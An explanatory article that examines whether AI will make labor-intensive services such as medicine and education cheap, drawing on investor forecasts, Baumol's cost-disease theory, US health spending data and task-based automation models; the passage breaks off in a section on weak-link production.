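# Will AI make medicine, teaching and other labor-intensive services cheap?

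## The dispute, and the difference between cost, price and spending

For decades, medical care and education have become more expensive relative to most other things people buy. A television costs a fraction of what it did in the 1990s, while a hospital stay or a year of college costs far more. Economists often attribute this to the cost disease, in which services that still need about as much human time as before become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Artificial intelligence programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can now do some of what people pay doctors and teachers for, including suggesting diagnoses, answering questions about drugs, explaining algebra and marking homework. If software supplies that expertise, each patient or pupil might need less human time, and the bill might shrink.

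Some technologists and investors expect it to shrink almost to nothing within a decade or two. Others expect medicine and schooling to stay expensive, because expertise is only part of these services and because laws and payment rules can prevent cheaper methods from lowering the bill.

### The forecasts

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, has made the boldest forecast. In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024), he predicted near-free tutors for every child and near-free physician expertise for everyone on earth. He expects AI to make a unit of expertise almost free, as the microprocessor did for a unit of computation. At a Forbes conference in New York, he said free or near-free doctors were 10 to 15 years away, at little more than the cost of computing, and allowed 20 to 25 years for full adoption, Quartz reported. By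 March 2026 he was excluding some procedures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, quotes him as expecting near-free health care apart from "interventional procedures like heart surgery". He has also said that abundance will come only if politics permits it, according to Fortune (2026). Khosla has a financial interest in the outcome, since his firm was the first institutional investor in OpenAI, putting in $50 million when the company was worth $1 billion.

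Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has made two opposing forecasts. In March 2023, he predicted a world in which a wall-sized television costs $100 and a four-year degree costs $1 million (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen*). He argued that regulation keeps new technology out of education, health care and housing, so prices rise there while they fall everywhere else. He said AI would change little because it was "already illegal across most of the economy".

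In the January 2026 interview *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, Andreessen (2026) considered the other case, in which AI transforms everything quickly. Firms would get more output from less input, goods and services would become plentiful, and competition would drive a $100 price to $10 and then to $1. The prices of health care and education would collapse too. He says this would require productivity to grow by about 10 to 50 percent a year, far above any rate on record, and he does not expect it. He thinks ChatGPT is "almost certainly a better doctor than your doctor", but it cannot get a license, and he describes doctors, nurses and hospitals as cartels that will block whatever threatens their jobs. He therefore predicts gradual change.

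Andreessen has an interest too. Guzman (2023) noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) reports that he now sits on the council that advises the US president on science and technology. An investor in AI medicine gains if lawmakers come to see licensing as the main obstacle, so this claim needs as much checking as Khosla's timetable.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, sells the product the other two are betting on. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, he wrote that the prices of many goods will eventually fall dramatically because the costs of intelligence and energy now limit much production. He also wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every 12 months. At a BlackRock event in March 2026, according to Futurism, he said he wanted AI to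 become "too cheap to meter".

Altman is much more cautious about medicine. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded on October 17, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that people will spend a lot more on health care and live to 98. Altman bet instead that health care "goes down a bit". He expects AI to help find cures, or very cheap treatments, for diseases that patients now manage with expensive drugs for years, and he expects the delivery of care to get cheaper as well. Most of the dispute is about the gap between a tenfold yearly fall in the price of AI and a slight fall in the price of medicine. AI is only one input to a medical visit, along with the rent, the nurse and the blood test.

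Many people who study health spending expect no fall in the near term. Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* reports that many experts think AI will raise costs, partly by generating more care. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, an evaluator of digital health products, told Axios that AI is clearly increasing administrative spending, but that on the clinical side "it could go either way". In the longer term, skeptics point to hands-on work that software cannot do, to licensing and liability, and to hospitals and insurers that can keep savings for themselves. In an essay on why air conditioners are cheap and repairing them is not, Andreessen's own firm, a16z, observes that people end up spending more on things that become more productive, because they buy so much more of them, and also on things that don't, because wages there have to keep up.

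### Four quantities that people call "cost"

Much of this disagreement arises because people are making claims about different things, such as price and total spending. In his essay, Khosla calculates that a million American doctors earning $300,000 each come to $300 billion. He thinks that total will probably stay the same over the next 10 to 20 years while the number of services grows tenfold. The price of a service would then fall by 90 percent, but spending would not fall. A few lines later, he doubts that American demand for medical care can grow tenfold, in which case spending on doctors would fall too. Altman told Cowen both that "we spend less on healthcare" and that health care gets cheaper, as though the two were the same claim.

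*Unit cost* is the cost of the staff time, rooms, equipment and supplies needed to produce one unit of a service, such as one visit or one pupil-year. *Price* is what the provider charges for that unit, which can be well above or below unit cost. *What the patient or family pays* is the part of the price that an insurer, employer or government does not cover. *Spending* is price times quantity, summed over everything bought.

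A hypothetical clinic provides 1,000 visits a year. Each visit costs the clinic $100 to produce. The clinic charges $120, of which the insurer pays $100 and the patient $20. The clinic then buys AI software that writes the notes and drafts the treatment plan, and its cost per visit drops to $60. The insurer bargains the price down to $110 but raises the patient's share to $30. The doctors now have time for people who had been on a waiting list, so the clinic provides 1,500 visits a year.

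| Quantity | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit cost | $100 | $60 | −40% |
| Price per visit | $120 | $110 | −8% |
| Patient pays per visit | $20 | $30 | +50% |
| Total spending | $120,000 | $165,000 | +38% |

An engineer looking at the first row would say that AI had made care much cheaper, while a patient looking at the third would say the opposite. Buyers received $10 of the $40 saved on each visit as a lower price, so the *pass-through*, the share of a fall in unit cost that buyers receive, is 25 percent. The clinic kept the other $30, and its yearly surplus rose from $20,000 to $75,000. The insurer now pays out $120,000 instead of $100,000 and will want to recover the difference in premiums. The extra spending was not wasted, because the clinic provided 500 more visits to people who had been waiting for them.

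The *nominal price* is the number of dollars on the bill, and the *relative price* is that number measured against other prices. If the clinic's charge rises from $120 to $126 while prices in general rise by 10 percent, the nominal price rises 5 percent but the relative price falls about 4.5 percent, because a charge that kept pace would have reached $132. Andreessen's claim about the television and the degree concerns relative prices, since it implies that one degree would cost as much as 10,000 wall-sized screens.

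AI could make a service cheaper in dollars but more expensive relative to other services. Suppose it cuts the price of drafting a contract by 90 percent and the price of a hospital stay by 10 percent. The stay would then cost nine times as many drafted contracts as it did before. Khosla also predicts, in the March 2026 podcast interview that Lichtenberg wrote up, that by 2040 $10,000 could buy more than a $100,000 income does today. That prediction is about prices in general, so it could come true even if medicine became more expensive relative to food or housing. Whether a family could then afford medicine would depend on how its income had changed.

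The last distinction is between the price of a service and the price of the result people want from it. People buy medical visits to get well and lessons to learn. If an AI-assisted visit costs half as much, but a patient needs three of them to bring down blood pressure that one ordinary visit used to control, the price per visit has halved but the price of controlled blood pressure has risen by half. A treatment can also be expensive per dose but cheap per healthy year, like a $50,000 drug that ends a disease costing $10,000 a year for twenty years. Altman's bet rests largely on treatments like that. Cowen's forecast of higher spending and longer lives is also compatible with a falling price per healthy year, though he and Altman disagree about total spending.

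An hour with an AI tutor may cost almost nothing, but parents and school boards want children who can read, and a child who ignores the tutor learns nothing. Statistics mostly count visits, hospital stays and pupil-years, which are far easier to count than health or learning. Payment is mostly based on the same units. Axios describes one exception, a trial by Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The trial pays providers when patients reach measured results, such as lower blood pressure.

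### Who pays

The official figures on US health spending come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet* lists national health spending of $5.3 trillion for 2024, or $15,474 per person. That was 18.0 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. TechTarget reported that the agency's actuaries have since estimated $5.7 trillion for 2025, or 18.4 percent of GDP.

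CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the rise in health spending in 2023 and 2024 mainly to people using more care and to changes in the kind of care they used, rather than to higher prices. CMS's actuaries gave a similar explanation for 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Making each visit cheaper would therefore not, by itself, stop this kind of growth.

Khosla's $300 billion is about 6 percent of what Americans spent on health in 2024. If every doctor worked for nothing and nothing else changed, about 94 percent of the bill would remain, including most of the $1.6 trillion that goes to hospitals and the $467 billion for prescription drugs. Khosla's answer is that robots will make most physical labor cheap and better science will make drugs cheap. But near-free health care then depends on those two separate forecasts as well as the one about expertise.

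Very little of the American total passes directly from patient to provider. CMS reports that private insurance paid 31 percent in 2024, Medicare 21 percent and Medicaid 18 percent, while patients paid 11 percent out of their own pockets. Insurers and governments get their money from somewhere, however, and CMS also sorts the same spending by who finances it:

| Who financed US health spending, 2024 | Share |
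| --- | --- |
| Federal government | 31% |
| Households | 28% |
| Private businesses | 18% |
| State and local governments | 16% |
| Other private sources | 6% |

The household share is much larger than 11 percent because it includes insurance premiums and the payroll taxes that support Medicare. Most economists think workers also bear much of the business share, since an employer that pays for insurance has less left for wages. An American whose doctor becomes cheaper may therefore pay the same amount at each visit. Any saving that does reach the patient comes later and is harder to notice, as a smaller premium, a better raise or a lower tax.

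American schooling is paid for differently. Public schools charge no tuition. State and local taxes cover most of their budgets, and the federal government contributes a smaller share. Families pay for private schools and tutors themselves. College students and their parents pay tuition, often with federal loans, and states subsidize their public universities. Colleges often give discounts, so the published price is a poor guide to what students and parents actually pay. A nearly free AI tutor would immediately save money for a family that now hires a tutor. For a family that relies on the public school, it would add to what the school provides, and the school's budget would change only if the school changed how it used its teachers.

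In tax-funded health systems, the price patients pay for a visit is often close to zero, whatever the visit costs to provide. Britain's National Health Service treats most patients without charge, and the government sets its budget. If AI lowers the cost of a visit there, patients will get shorter waits or more treatment, but taxpayers will save money only if ministers cut the budget. Germany and several other countries rely on compulsory insurance that workers and employers fund out of wages, so a saving there would lower contribution rates.

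In many poor countries, households pay for much of their medical care in cash when they fall ill, and foreign donors finance much of what governments provide. Public primary school is officially free in most places, but parents commonly pay for uniforms, books and exams, and many pay for cheap private schools. Lower prices would reach these families directly, without going through an insurer. Many also live far from any doctor, so their alternative to an AI consultation is often no consultation, though they would still have to pay for any medicine the AI prescribed. Khosla imagines that a village in India could offer him better care than a primary care doctor at Stanford, because the village would meet less resistance in adopting AI.

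## Why services have grown dearer than goods

Adjusted for inflation, a new car cost about half as much in 2016 as in 1950, but maintaining a car cost about 75 percent more. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) reports the same split between goods and services across the American economy. Home appliances fell to about a seventh of their 1950 price, while health care more than tripled in price and schools and colleges became more than five times as expensive.

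The best-known explanation began with *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), in which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras, theaters and other performing companies were always short of money. A Schubert string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did in his lifetime, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or fewer people would become musicians. Baumol turned the argument into a model of the whole economy in a 1967 article, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*.

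### The two-sector model

Baumol modeled the economy as two sectors. Productivity (output per hour of work) grows steadily in the progressive sector, which makes goods, and slowly or not at all in the stagnant sector, which provides services. Labor is the only input, and workers can move between the sectors, so both have to pay the same hourly wage.

Call that wage *w*. Suppose a worker can produce *G* goods in an hour, or *S* units of the service. One good then costs *w/G* to make, and one unit of the service costs *w/S*. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, the relative price of the service is

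(*w/S*) ÷ (*w/G*) = *G/S*

The wage cancels out, so the relative price depends only on the ratio of the two productivities. The relative price grows at roughly the difference between their growth rates.

Suppose a worker can sew ten shirts or teach one lesson in an hour, and earns $20 either way. A shirt costs $2 and a lesson costs $20, or ten shirts. Sewing then becomes 2 percent more productive each year, while teaching stays as it was. After 35 years, a worker can sew about 20 shirts an hour. If shirts still sell for $2, the factory can pay $40 an hour, the school has to match that wage, and a lesson costs $40. If wages stay at $20 instead, shirts fall to $1 and a lesson still costs $20. In both cases, the relative price of a lesson has doubled, from ten shirts to 20.

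The same formula applies to AI. The table below gives four hypothetical combinations of productivity growth over 20 years.

| Yearly productivity growth outside medicine | Yearly productivity growth in medicine | Relative price of medicine after 20 years | Medicine that an hour's pay buys after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0% | +49% | unchanged |
| 4% | 1% | +80% | +22% |
| 4% | 4% | unchanged | +119% |
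| 2% | 4% | −32% | +119% |

In the second row, AI has made medicine more productive than in the first row, but medicine is still relatively more expensive than it would have been without AI, because AI has raised productivity even more in the rest of the economy. If programmers, accountants and factories adopt AI faster than hospitals do, their rising productivity will push up the wages that hospitals have to pay. Medicine becomes cheaper relative to other things only if its productivity grows faster than productivity elsewhere.

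### Why society can still afford the service

A service's relative price can rise without making the service unaffordable, as the last column of the table shows. The price of a lesson, measured in hours of pay, is *1/S*, which depends only on productivity in teaching. In the shirt example, a lesson cost one hour's pay both at the start and 35 years later.

Helland and Tabarrok use Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 as an example. It takes four players 40 minutes to perform, or about 2.7 hours of labor. At an average production worker's inflation-adjusted pay, that labor was worth about $3 in 1826 and about $70 in 2010. The performance had become 23 times as expensive relative to other goods, but an average worker still had to work 2.7 hours to pay for it.

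The arithmetic is even more favorable for a whole society. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers sew and 20 teach. If sewing productivity doubles, the society can have as many lessons as before and twice as many shirts. If people would rather keep lessons and shirts in the same proportion, about 13 workers can move from sewing to teaching, and everyone gets two-thirds more of both. The share of income spent on lessons then rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, and it reaches 50 percent after another 35 years, when sewing productivity has doubled again. A finance minister who looks only at that share could mistake its rise for a crisis, even though people have more lessons and more shirts.

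This reasoning applies to the average worker, but some workers' pay has grown much more than others'. Helland and Tabarrok report that the real incomes of American physicians and nurses have roughly tripled since 1960, while those of barbers and bus drivers have hardly risen. A bus driver therefore has to work about three times as long as in 1960 to pay for an hour of a nurse's time. The barbers' incomes also conflict with the simple model, in which everyone's pay rises together. Helland and Tabarrok rely on a narrower version, in which pay has risen mainly for educated workers, so prices rise most in services that employ many of them and cannot easily use fewer.

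### What the data show

The most direct test, in *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2008), used data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus found that each percentage point of slower productivity growth went with about one percentage point of faster price growth. Output also grew more slowly in industries with slow productivity growth, so on the whole people bought relatively less of what had become expensive. Medicine and education were exceptions, since Americans bought more of both.

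Helland and Tabarrok repeated the exercise for 139 industries, including many services, from 1987 to 2016. They used multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including labor, machines and materials. Prices again rose most where productivity grew least. They also sorted industries into quarters by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education. Prices rose fastest in industries that were in both the quarter with the slowest productivity growth and the quarter with the most educated workers.

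Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index overstates the rise in prices, it understates productivity growth by the same amount, and the industry will seem to fit Baumol's theory whether or not it does. This matters most for services like medicine, where price indexes are least reliable.

Hartwig (2008), in *What drives health care expenditure?*, tested Baumol's theory without using health prices. He reasoned that if productivity in medicine lags, health spending should grow faster whenever wages across the whole economy rise by more than productivity does. He found this link in 19 rich countries. Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024), in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, extended the test to 23 countries and the years 1971 to 2019. With income growth held constant, an extra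 percentage point of wage growth beyond productivity growth went with 0.65 to 0.80 points of extra growth in health spending. The link was stronger for long-term care, such as nursing homes, than for the rest of medicine, as one would expect because most long-term care is hands-on time.

These results are weaker than they look. Celebi and colleagues describe them as correlations and do not claim to show causes. They also note that several other studies apply a correction to Hartwig's measure that cuts the estimated effect to about a tenth, and that one of them, on Canada, concluded that the cost disease may not matter much there. Another problem is that Hartwig's measure, once adjusted for inflation, is simply the growth of wages as a share of national income. In Baumol's model that share never changes, because wages are the only income. In real economies it can rise because unions have become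 stronger or a recession has cut profits, and neither has much to do with uneven productivity.

*Rising health spending, new medical technology and Baumol effect*, a study from the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, found that faster productivity growth across the economy leads to higher health spending. But productivity growth also makes people richer, and richer people may want more medicine.

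Helland and Tabarrok calculate that American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars, about five and a half times as much. Spending on instruction per teacher, nearly all of it pay and benefits, rose by a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about two came mainly from employing more teachers and other staff per pupil. Medicine followed a similar path, with physicians' real incomes tripling after 1960 while the number of physicians per person more than doubled. The cost disease can explain the rise in pay but not the extra teachers and doctors.

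### Rival explanations

Rising income is one possible explanation. Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that as people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while an extra year to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. They should therefore want to spend a growing share of income on health, perhaps 30 percent or more by 2050. Helland and Tabarrok object that this explains why people buy more medicine but not why its price rises. They also cite a study of oil booms by Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, in which health spending rose less than in proportion to local incomes, so income alone could not have raised medicine's share. That evidence is limited because an oil boom in Texas does not change which drugs the world's companies develop, whereas decades of growth in every rich country might.

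New treatments are the other main reason for buying more medicine. A patient with a failing heart can now buy surgery, drugs and scans, whereas in 1950 little was available except bed rest. Smith and Newhouse (2026), in *Health-Care Spending Growth Has Slowed*, attribute 43 percent of the growth in American health spending between 1970 and 2019 to rising income and 35 percent to medical technology. In 19 other rich countries the figures were 57 and 21 percent. Their figure for technology is the growth left over after they accounted for other causes, so it also includes whatever they failed to measure. Both estimates concern spending and are compatible with a large Baumol effect on prices.

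Finkelstein (2026), in *Slowdown in Health Care Spending Growth*, summarizes research showing that when insurance pays for more care, companies invent more treatments for it to cover. These treatments make illness more expensive, which makes people want more insurance.

Many critics argue that prices rise because subsidies such as public insurance and student loans let people pay more, while limits on training places, licenses and new institutions stop supply from keeping up. Helland and Tabarrok reply that costs rose at similar rates in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete for students. Health spending also stayed close to its long-run path relative to income through the creation of Medicare and Medicaid and the passage of the Affordable Care Act in 2010. They add that Americans bought more medicine and education as prices rose, whereas people normally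 buy less of something when its price rises.

The last argument does not rule out subsidies, because a subsidy also raises the price and the quantity bought. Helland and Tabarrok's own figures contain signs that supply matters. Lawyers, dentists and pharmacists roughly doubled their real incomes while physicians tripled theirs, and limits on the number of new doctors could explain part of the difference. But nurses also tripled their incomes, even though the number of nurses per person more than doubled.

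Cuts in subsidies have done more to raise college tuition than growth in subsidies has. Students at American public colleges paid about half the cost of their education in 2000 and nearly three-quarters in 2015, according to Helland and Tabarrok. Much of the increase that families noticed therefore came from shifting costs from taxpayers to students, which no gain in teaching productivity would have prevented.

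Market power may do more to explain why American prices are high than why they have kept rising. A hospital that buys its only local rival can raise its prices, but only to a point, so market power would have to keep growing to explain sixty years of rising prices. Helland and Tabarrok found almost no relationship between an industry's price growth and the share of its national sales held by the four largest firms, once they set aside tobacco and petroleum. But national shares are a poor measure of hospitals' market power, since patients mostly choose among nearby hospitals, and one with no local competitor may have a tiny share of national sales. Helland and Tabarrok also found no clear link between price growth and the amount of federal regulation, which is a notable result from the Mercatus Center because it promotes market solutions.

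Administrative costs can likewise be high without explaining why spending has risen. According to Helland and Tabarrok, the United States has 2.2 administrative workers for every office-based physician, twice as many as Canada. But for administration to explain most of the growth in American health spending since 1950, it would now have to make up about 82 percent of that spending. In public colleges, administration stayed between 15.7 and 17 percent of spending from 1980 to 2014, contrary to the common belief that deans and diversity officers have driven up tuition.

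Finally, some of the measured price increase may reflect better quality. A heart operation today is safer than one in 1990 and the patient recovers sooner, so a price index that treats the two as the same product overstates inflation and misses a gain in productivity. Helland and Tabarrok accept this for medicine, but they point out that indexes with better adjustments for quality, though they show smaller price increases, still imply productivity growth far below that of manufacturing. Better quality is a much weaker explanation for schools, because the mathematics scores of American 17-year-olds barely changed between 1978 and 2012 while spending per pupil roughly doubled.

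The cost disease is the best single explanation for why the relative prices of medicine and education have risen for so long, in so many countries with such different institutions. It does not explain total spending well, because much of the growth in spending comes from people using more care and from more kinds of care being available.

### The slowdown since 2010

Baumol wrote in 1967 that relative costs in stagnant services would rise "cumulatively and without limit". But American health spending has recently risen little relative to GDP. It was 17.2 percent of GDP in 2010, and official forecasts implied that it would reach 21.2 percent by 2024. Cutler and Klarnet (2026) point out in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* that it reached only 18.0 percent. The difference was worth almost $1 trillion in 2024. Health spending has not grown so slowly relative to GDP in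 any other 14-year period since records began in 1960.

Cutler and Klarnet divide the shortfall among five causes, which together explain between two-thirds and five-sixths of it.

| Cause | Share of the shortfall | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower growth in prices | 24% | Smaller yearly increases in what private insurers pay hospitals |
| Technology that saves money | 21% | Surgery that no longer requires a hospital stay |
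| Weaker demand | 10–26% | Larger deductibles, and insurers that must approve a scan in advance |
| Less need for care | 7% | Less smoking, fewer births |
| Products that become cheaper with age | 6% | Drugs whose patents have expired |

Knee and hip replacements show how technology can save money in a hands-on service. In the early 2000s, a surgeon made a cut 10 to 12 inches long, the patient spent about five days in the hospital, and three in ten patients then went to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Surgeons learned to work through several small cuts, anesthesia improved, and by 2024 more than three-quarters of Medicare patients who had these operations were not admitted to the hospital. Cutler and Klarnet estimate that major surgery costs about 40 percent less when the patient is not admitted. The surgeon still spends time on each knee, but productivity, long stagnant in medicine,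 has risen here because the patient needs far fewer hours from nurses, cooks and cleaners.

Between 2000 and 2010, the prices that private insurers paid hospitals rose 2.3 percentage points a year faster than general inflation. From 2011 to 2024, the gap was only 0.5 points, though Cutler and Klarnet note that hospitals offset some of this slowdown by classifying patients as sicker in order to charge more. The slowdown is partly consistent with Baumol's theory. Productivity and incomes in the wider economy also grew more slowly than in earlier decades, and in his model that weakens the upward pressure on hospital wages. If AI speeds up growth elsewhere, that pressure will increase again.

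Government policy probably contributed less to the slowdown in health spending growth than its designers hoped. Smith and Newhouse date the slowdown to 2004, six years before the Affordable Care Act, and find it across 20 rich countries. The act's payment reforms aimed to make doctors in expensive regions practice more like those in cheap ones. Finkelstein found that spending did grow more slowly in the expensive regions, but that this pattern predated the national slowdown.

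It is also unclear how long the slowdown will last. US health spending grew by 7.4 percent in 2023 and 7.2 percent in 2024, according to the official accounts quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Health care spending makes up 18% of the US Economy* (2026). Growth then eased to 5.8 percent in the year to June 2026, slightly less than GDP growth, with health at 18.3 percent of the economy, according to Altarum's *HSEI Spending Brief August 2026* (2026). Government forecasters expect an aging population to push the share to 20.3 percent within about a decade, as Conversable Economist's *Bending the Curve of Health Care Costs at Last* (2026) reports. Smith and Newhouse also expect growth to pick up somewhat, though not to its old rate.

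### Which of these causes AI could change

AI most directly affects slow productivity growth in services. How much it can help depends on whether the customer is buying a result or a person's time. Helland and Tabarrok observe that people don't care how many hours of labor went into a car but do care how much attention they get from a doctor or a masseur. AI can take over a radiologist's measurements without the patient noticing, but replacing a nurse's company at a bedside would change the service itself. The tasks that people still do can also limit the total saving.

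AI could either raise or lower wages in medicine and teaching. Hospitals compete with software companies, banks and law firms for talented people. Helland and Tabarrok argue that training more programmers and engineers would make medicine cheaper, because it would lower the price of skill in general. AI that replaced programmers and lawyers would have a similar effect, because people who now have better-paid options would find nursing and teaching more attractive. But if AI makes the remaining programmers and lawyers far more productive, their pay will rise, and hospitals and schools will have to raise wages too.

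Administration is an obvious target for savings, even though it did not cause the long rise in costs. David Cutler, first author of the study of the slowdown, told TechTarget that administration takes up about a quarter of health care spending. Halving that work would save roughly an eighth of the total, unless insurers' and hospitals' programs generated more claims and disputes for each other to process. The reduction would happen once, and costs could then start rising again from a lower level.

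AI might help researchers find cheap cures, or expensive drugs for conditions that are now untreatable. Much depends on what insurers and governments will pay for. Finkelstein cites evidence that companies respond to what will be covered. When the firms that manage drug benefits for American insurers began refusing to cover some new drugs, research fell markedly in the drug classes where refusal was most likely.

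AI alone would do little about a hospital monopoly, a cap on training places or a cut in state funding for colleges. It could also increase demand for medicine by making people richer. If an AI-assisted visit catches a cancer that an ordinary visit would have missed, official statistics may still record one visit at the same price and no gain in productivity.

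## What happens to cost when AI does part of the work

A doctor's visit for a painful knee involves many tasks. Someone books the appointment, takes the patient's history, bends the knee to find where it hurts, decides whether to order a scan, and sends the insurer a bill. The clinic also needs a room and perhaps a scanner. Economists who study automation treat every good or service as a bundle of tasks performed by people or machines, and ask how the cost of the bundle changes when machines take over some of the tasks.

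### The unit-cost formula

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use a standard version of this approach to study tax-funded services such as health care and education in Europe. In their model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them more cheaply. *I* is the share of tasks that machines do. *R* is the cost of renting a machine, and *A* is how much work the machine gets through, so *R/A* is the cost of one task done by machine. *W* is the wage, which is also the cost of one task done by a person. If every task takes an equal share of spending, the unit cost *P* is

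P = (R/A)^I × W^(1−I)

Suppose each task costs $20 when a person does it and $5 when a machine does. If people do everything, *I* is zero and the service costs $20. If machines do half the tasks, the service costs the square root of 5 × 20, which is $10.

From there, the cost falls to about $7 if machines take over three-quarters of the tasks instead of half, falls to $5 if machine work drops to a quarter of its price, or $1.25 a task, and rises to about $14 if the wage doubles to $40. A 1 percent fall in the cost of machine work lowers unit cost by about *I* percent, and a 1 percent rise in wages raises it by about 1 − *I* percent.

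Cheaper AI therefore lowers the cost of a service only in proportion to the share of the work it does. The price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to a study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, whose abstract Taylor (2026) reprints in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. If AI did 1 percent of the tasks in a hospital stay, another thousandfold fall in its price would cut the cost of the stay by about 7 percent.

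Bastani and colleagues use much smaller numbers in their main scenario. Automating a task at first cuts its cost by 20 percent, and machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector but only 2.5 percent in public services. If wages stayed the same, that would lower the unit cost of public services by about 0.6 percent.

Wages would probably change, because they also depend on automation in other sectors, as in Baumol's model. Bastani and colleagues show that services can become relatively more expensive even when machines take over the same number of extra tasks in every sector. Suppose machines do 40 percent of tasks in the private sector and 20 percent in services, and a task done by machine costs half as much as one unit of private goods. If both shares rise by ten percentage points, wages rise by 26 percent, and services become about 5 percent more expensive relative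 to goods because they use more labor. An hour's pay would still buy about a fifth more of the service than before.

The formula gives absurd results when machine work is free. *R/A* is then zero, so the whole service costs nothing if machines do any part of it. Heart surgery, for example, would be free at a hospital with free billing software. This happens because, in the formula, a provider can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, so enough billing could replace a surgeon.

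### A service that costs 100

The opposite assumption is that every unit of a service needs a fixed amount of each task. Suppose an imaginary medical service costs 100 to produce: 30 for clinical judgment, 30 for hands-on labor, 20 for administration, and 20 for equipment, buildings and drugs. AI then does all of the judgment and three-quarters of the administration at no cost. In the last column, the remaining staff's wages also rise by half.

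| Component | Before AI | With AI | With AI and wages up by half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical judgment | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands-on labor | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Administration | 20 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Equipment, buildings and drugs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 72.5 |

AI has made the most highly trained part of the service free, but the service still costs more than half of what it did, and higher wages then cancel almost two-fifths of the saving. Without AI, though, the same rise in wages would have pushed the cost from 100 to 140, about twice what the service costs with AI.

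Further progress in AI would save little. Software could still take over the last 5 units of administration, but the other 50 are hands-on labor and physical things. Hands-on labor's share of the cost has risen from 30 percent to 55 percent, so its price now matters much more than the price of software. If the AI cost a tenth as much as the work it replaced, instead of being free, it would add only 4.5 units. The tenfold yearly fall in AI prices that Altman describes could therefore save at most 4.5 units.

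### What a dollar of American health spending buys

That example uses round numbers for a single service. For the country as a whole, the official accounts sort health spending by who receives it. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physician and clinical services accounted for 21 percent of American health spending in 2024, or $1.1 trillion, compared with 31 percent for hospitals and 9 percent for prescription drugs. The 21 percent includes what medical practices spend on receptionists, nurses, rent and supplies, as well as doctors' pay.

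*The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, by Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, uses tax records to put doctors' average earnings at $350,000 a year and their total earnings at 8.6 percent of national health spending. That share is higher than the roughly 6 percent implied by Khosla's figures, partly because a quarter of doctors' earnings is business income, which surveys tend to miss.

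Figures that include nurses are older. AJMC's *Following the Money in Healthcare* covers hospitals, physicians' offices and clinics, and outpatient services, which made up about half of health spending in 2012. Half of their revenue went to workers, including roughly 23 percent of revenue that went to the wages and benefits of physicians and nurses. This 23 percent equals about 11 percent of all health spending. Adding the business income that Gottlieb and colleagues found would raise that share to 13 or 14 percent, though this leaves out nurses who work elsewhere, such as in nursing homes.

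Estimates for all health workers are even rougher. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC 2022) estimated that wages totaled $1.5 trillion in 2020, or 39 percent of health spending, with a range of $0.9 trillion to $2.3 trillion. In Medicare data from 258 hospitals, wages averaged 38 percent of spending but ranged from 14 to 91 percent, probably in large part because hospitals differ in what they count as wages. The other 61 percent of national spending goes to drugs, supplies, equipment, buildings, outside services and profits. Some of that also pays workers, such as drug company chemists and hospital builders, so AI could reduce it too, but only by changing how those industries work.

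These figures suggest a smaller saving than in the 100-unit example. Cutler estimates that administration makes up about a quarter of American health spending. If AI did three-quarters of that work and everything doctors do, it would save about 19 percent of health spending on administration and 8.6 percent on doctors' pay, or roughly 27 percent in total. Doctors' own paperwork is counted in both figures, so the true saving would be somewhat lower, though AI might also replace some of nurses' and technicians' judgment. The example, with 30 percent for judgment, is closer to an office consultation than to the health system as a whole.

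### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later named after them a theory of production in which one bad component can ruin the value of all the others. Economists now use the term *weak link* for any essential task that limits output when everything else improves.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole American economy. In its model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks combine into output with an *elasticity of substitution* below one, which means that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Even if machines did unlimited amounts of every task but one, output would still be limited by how much of the last task people could do.

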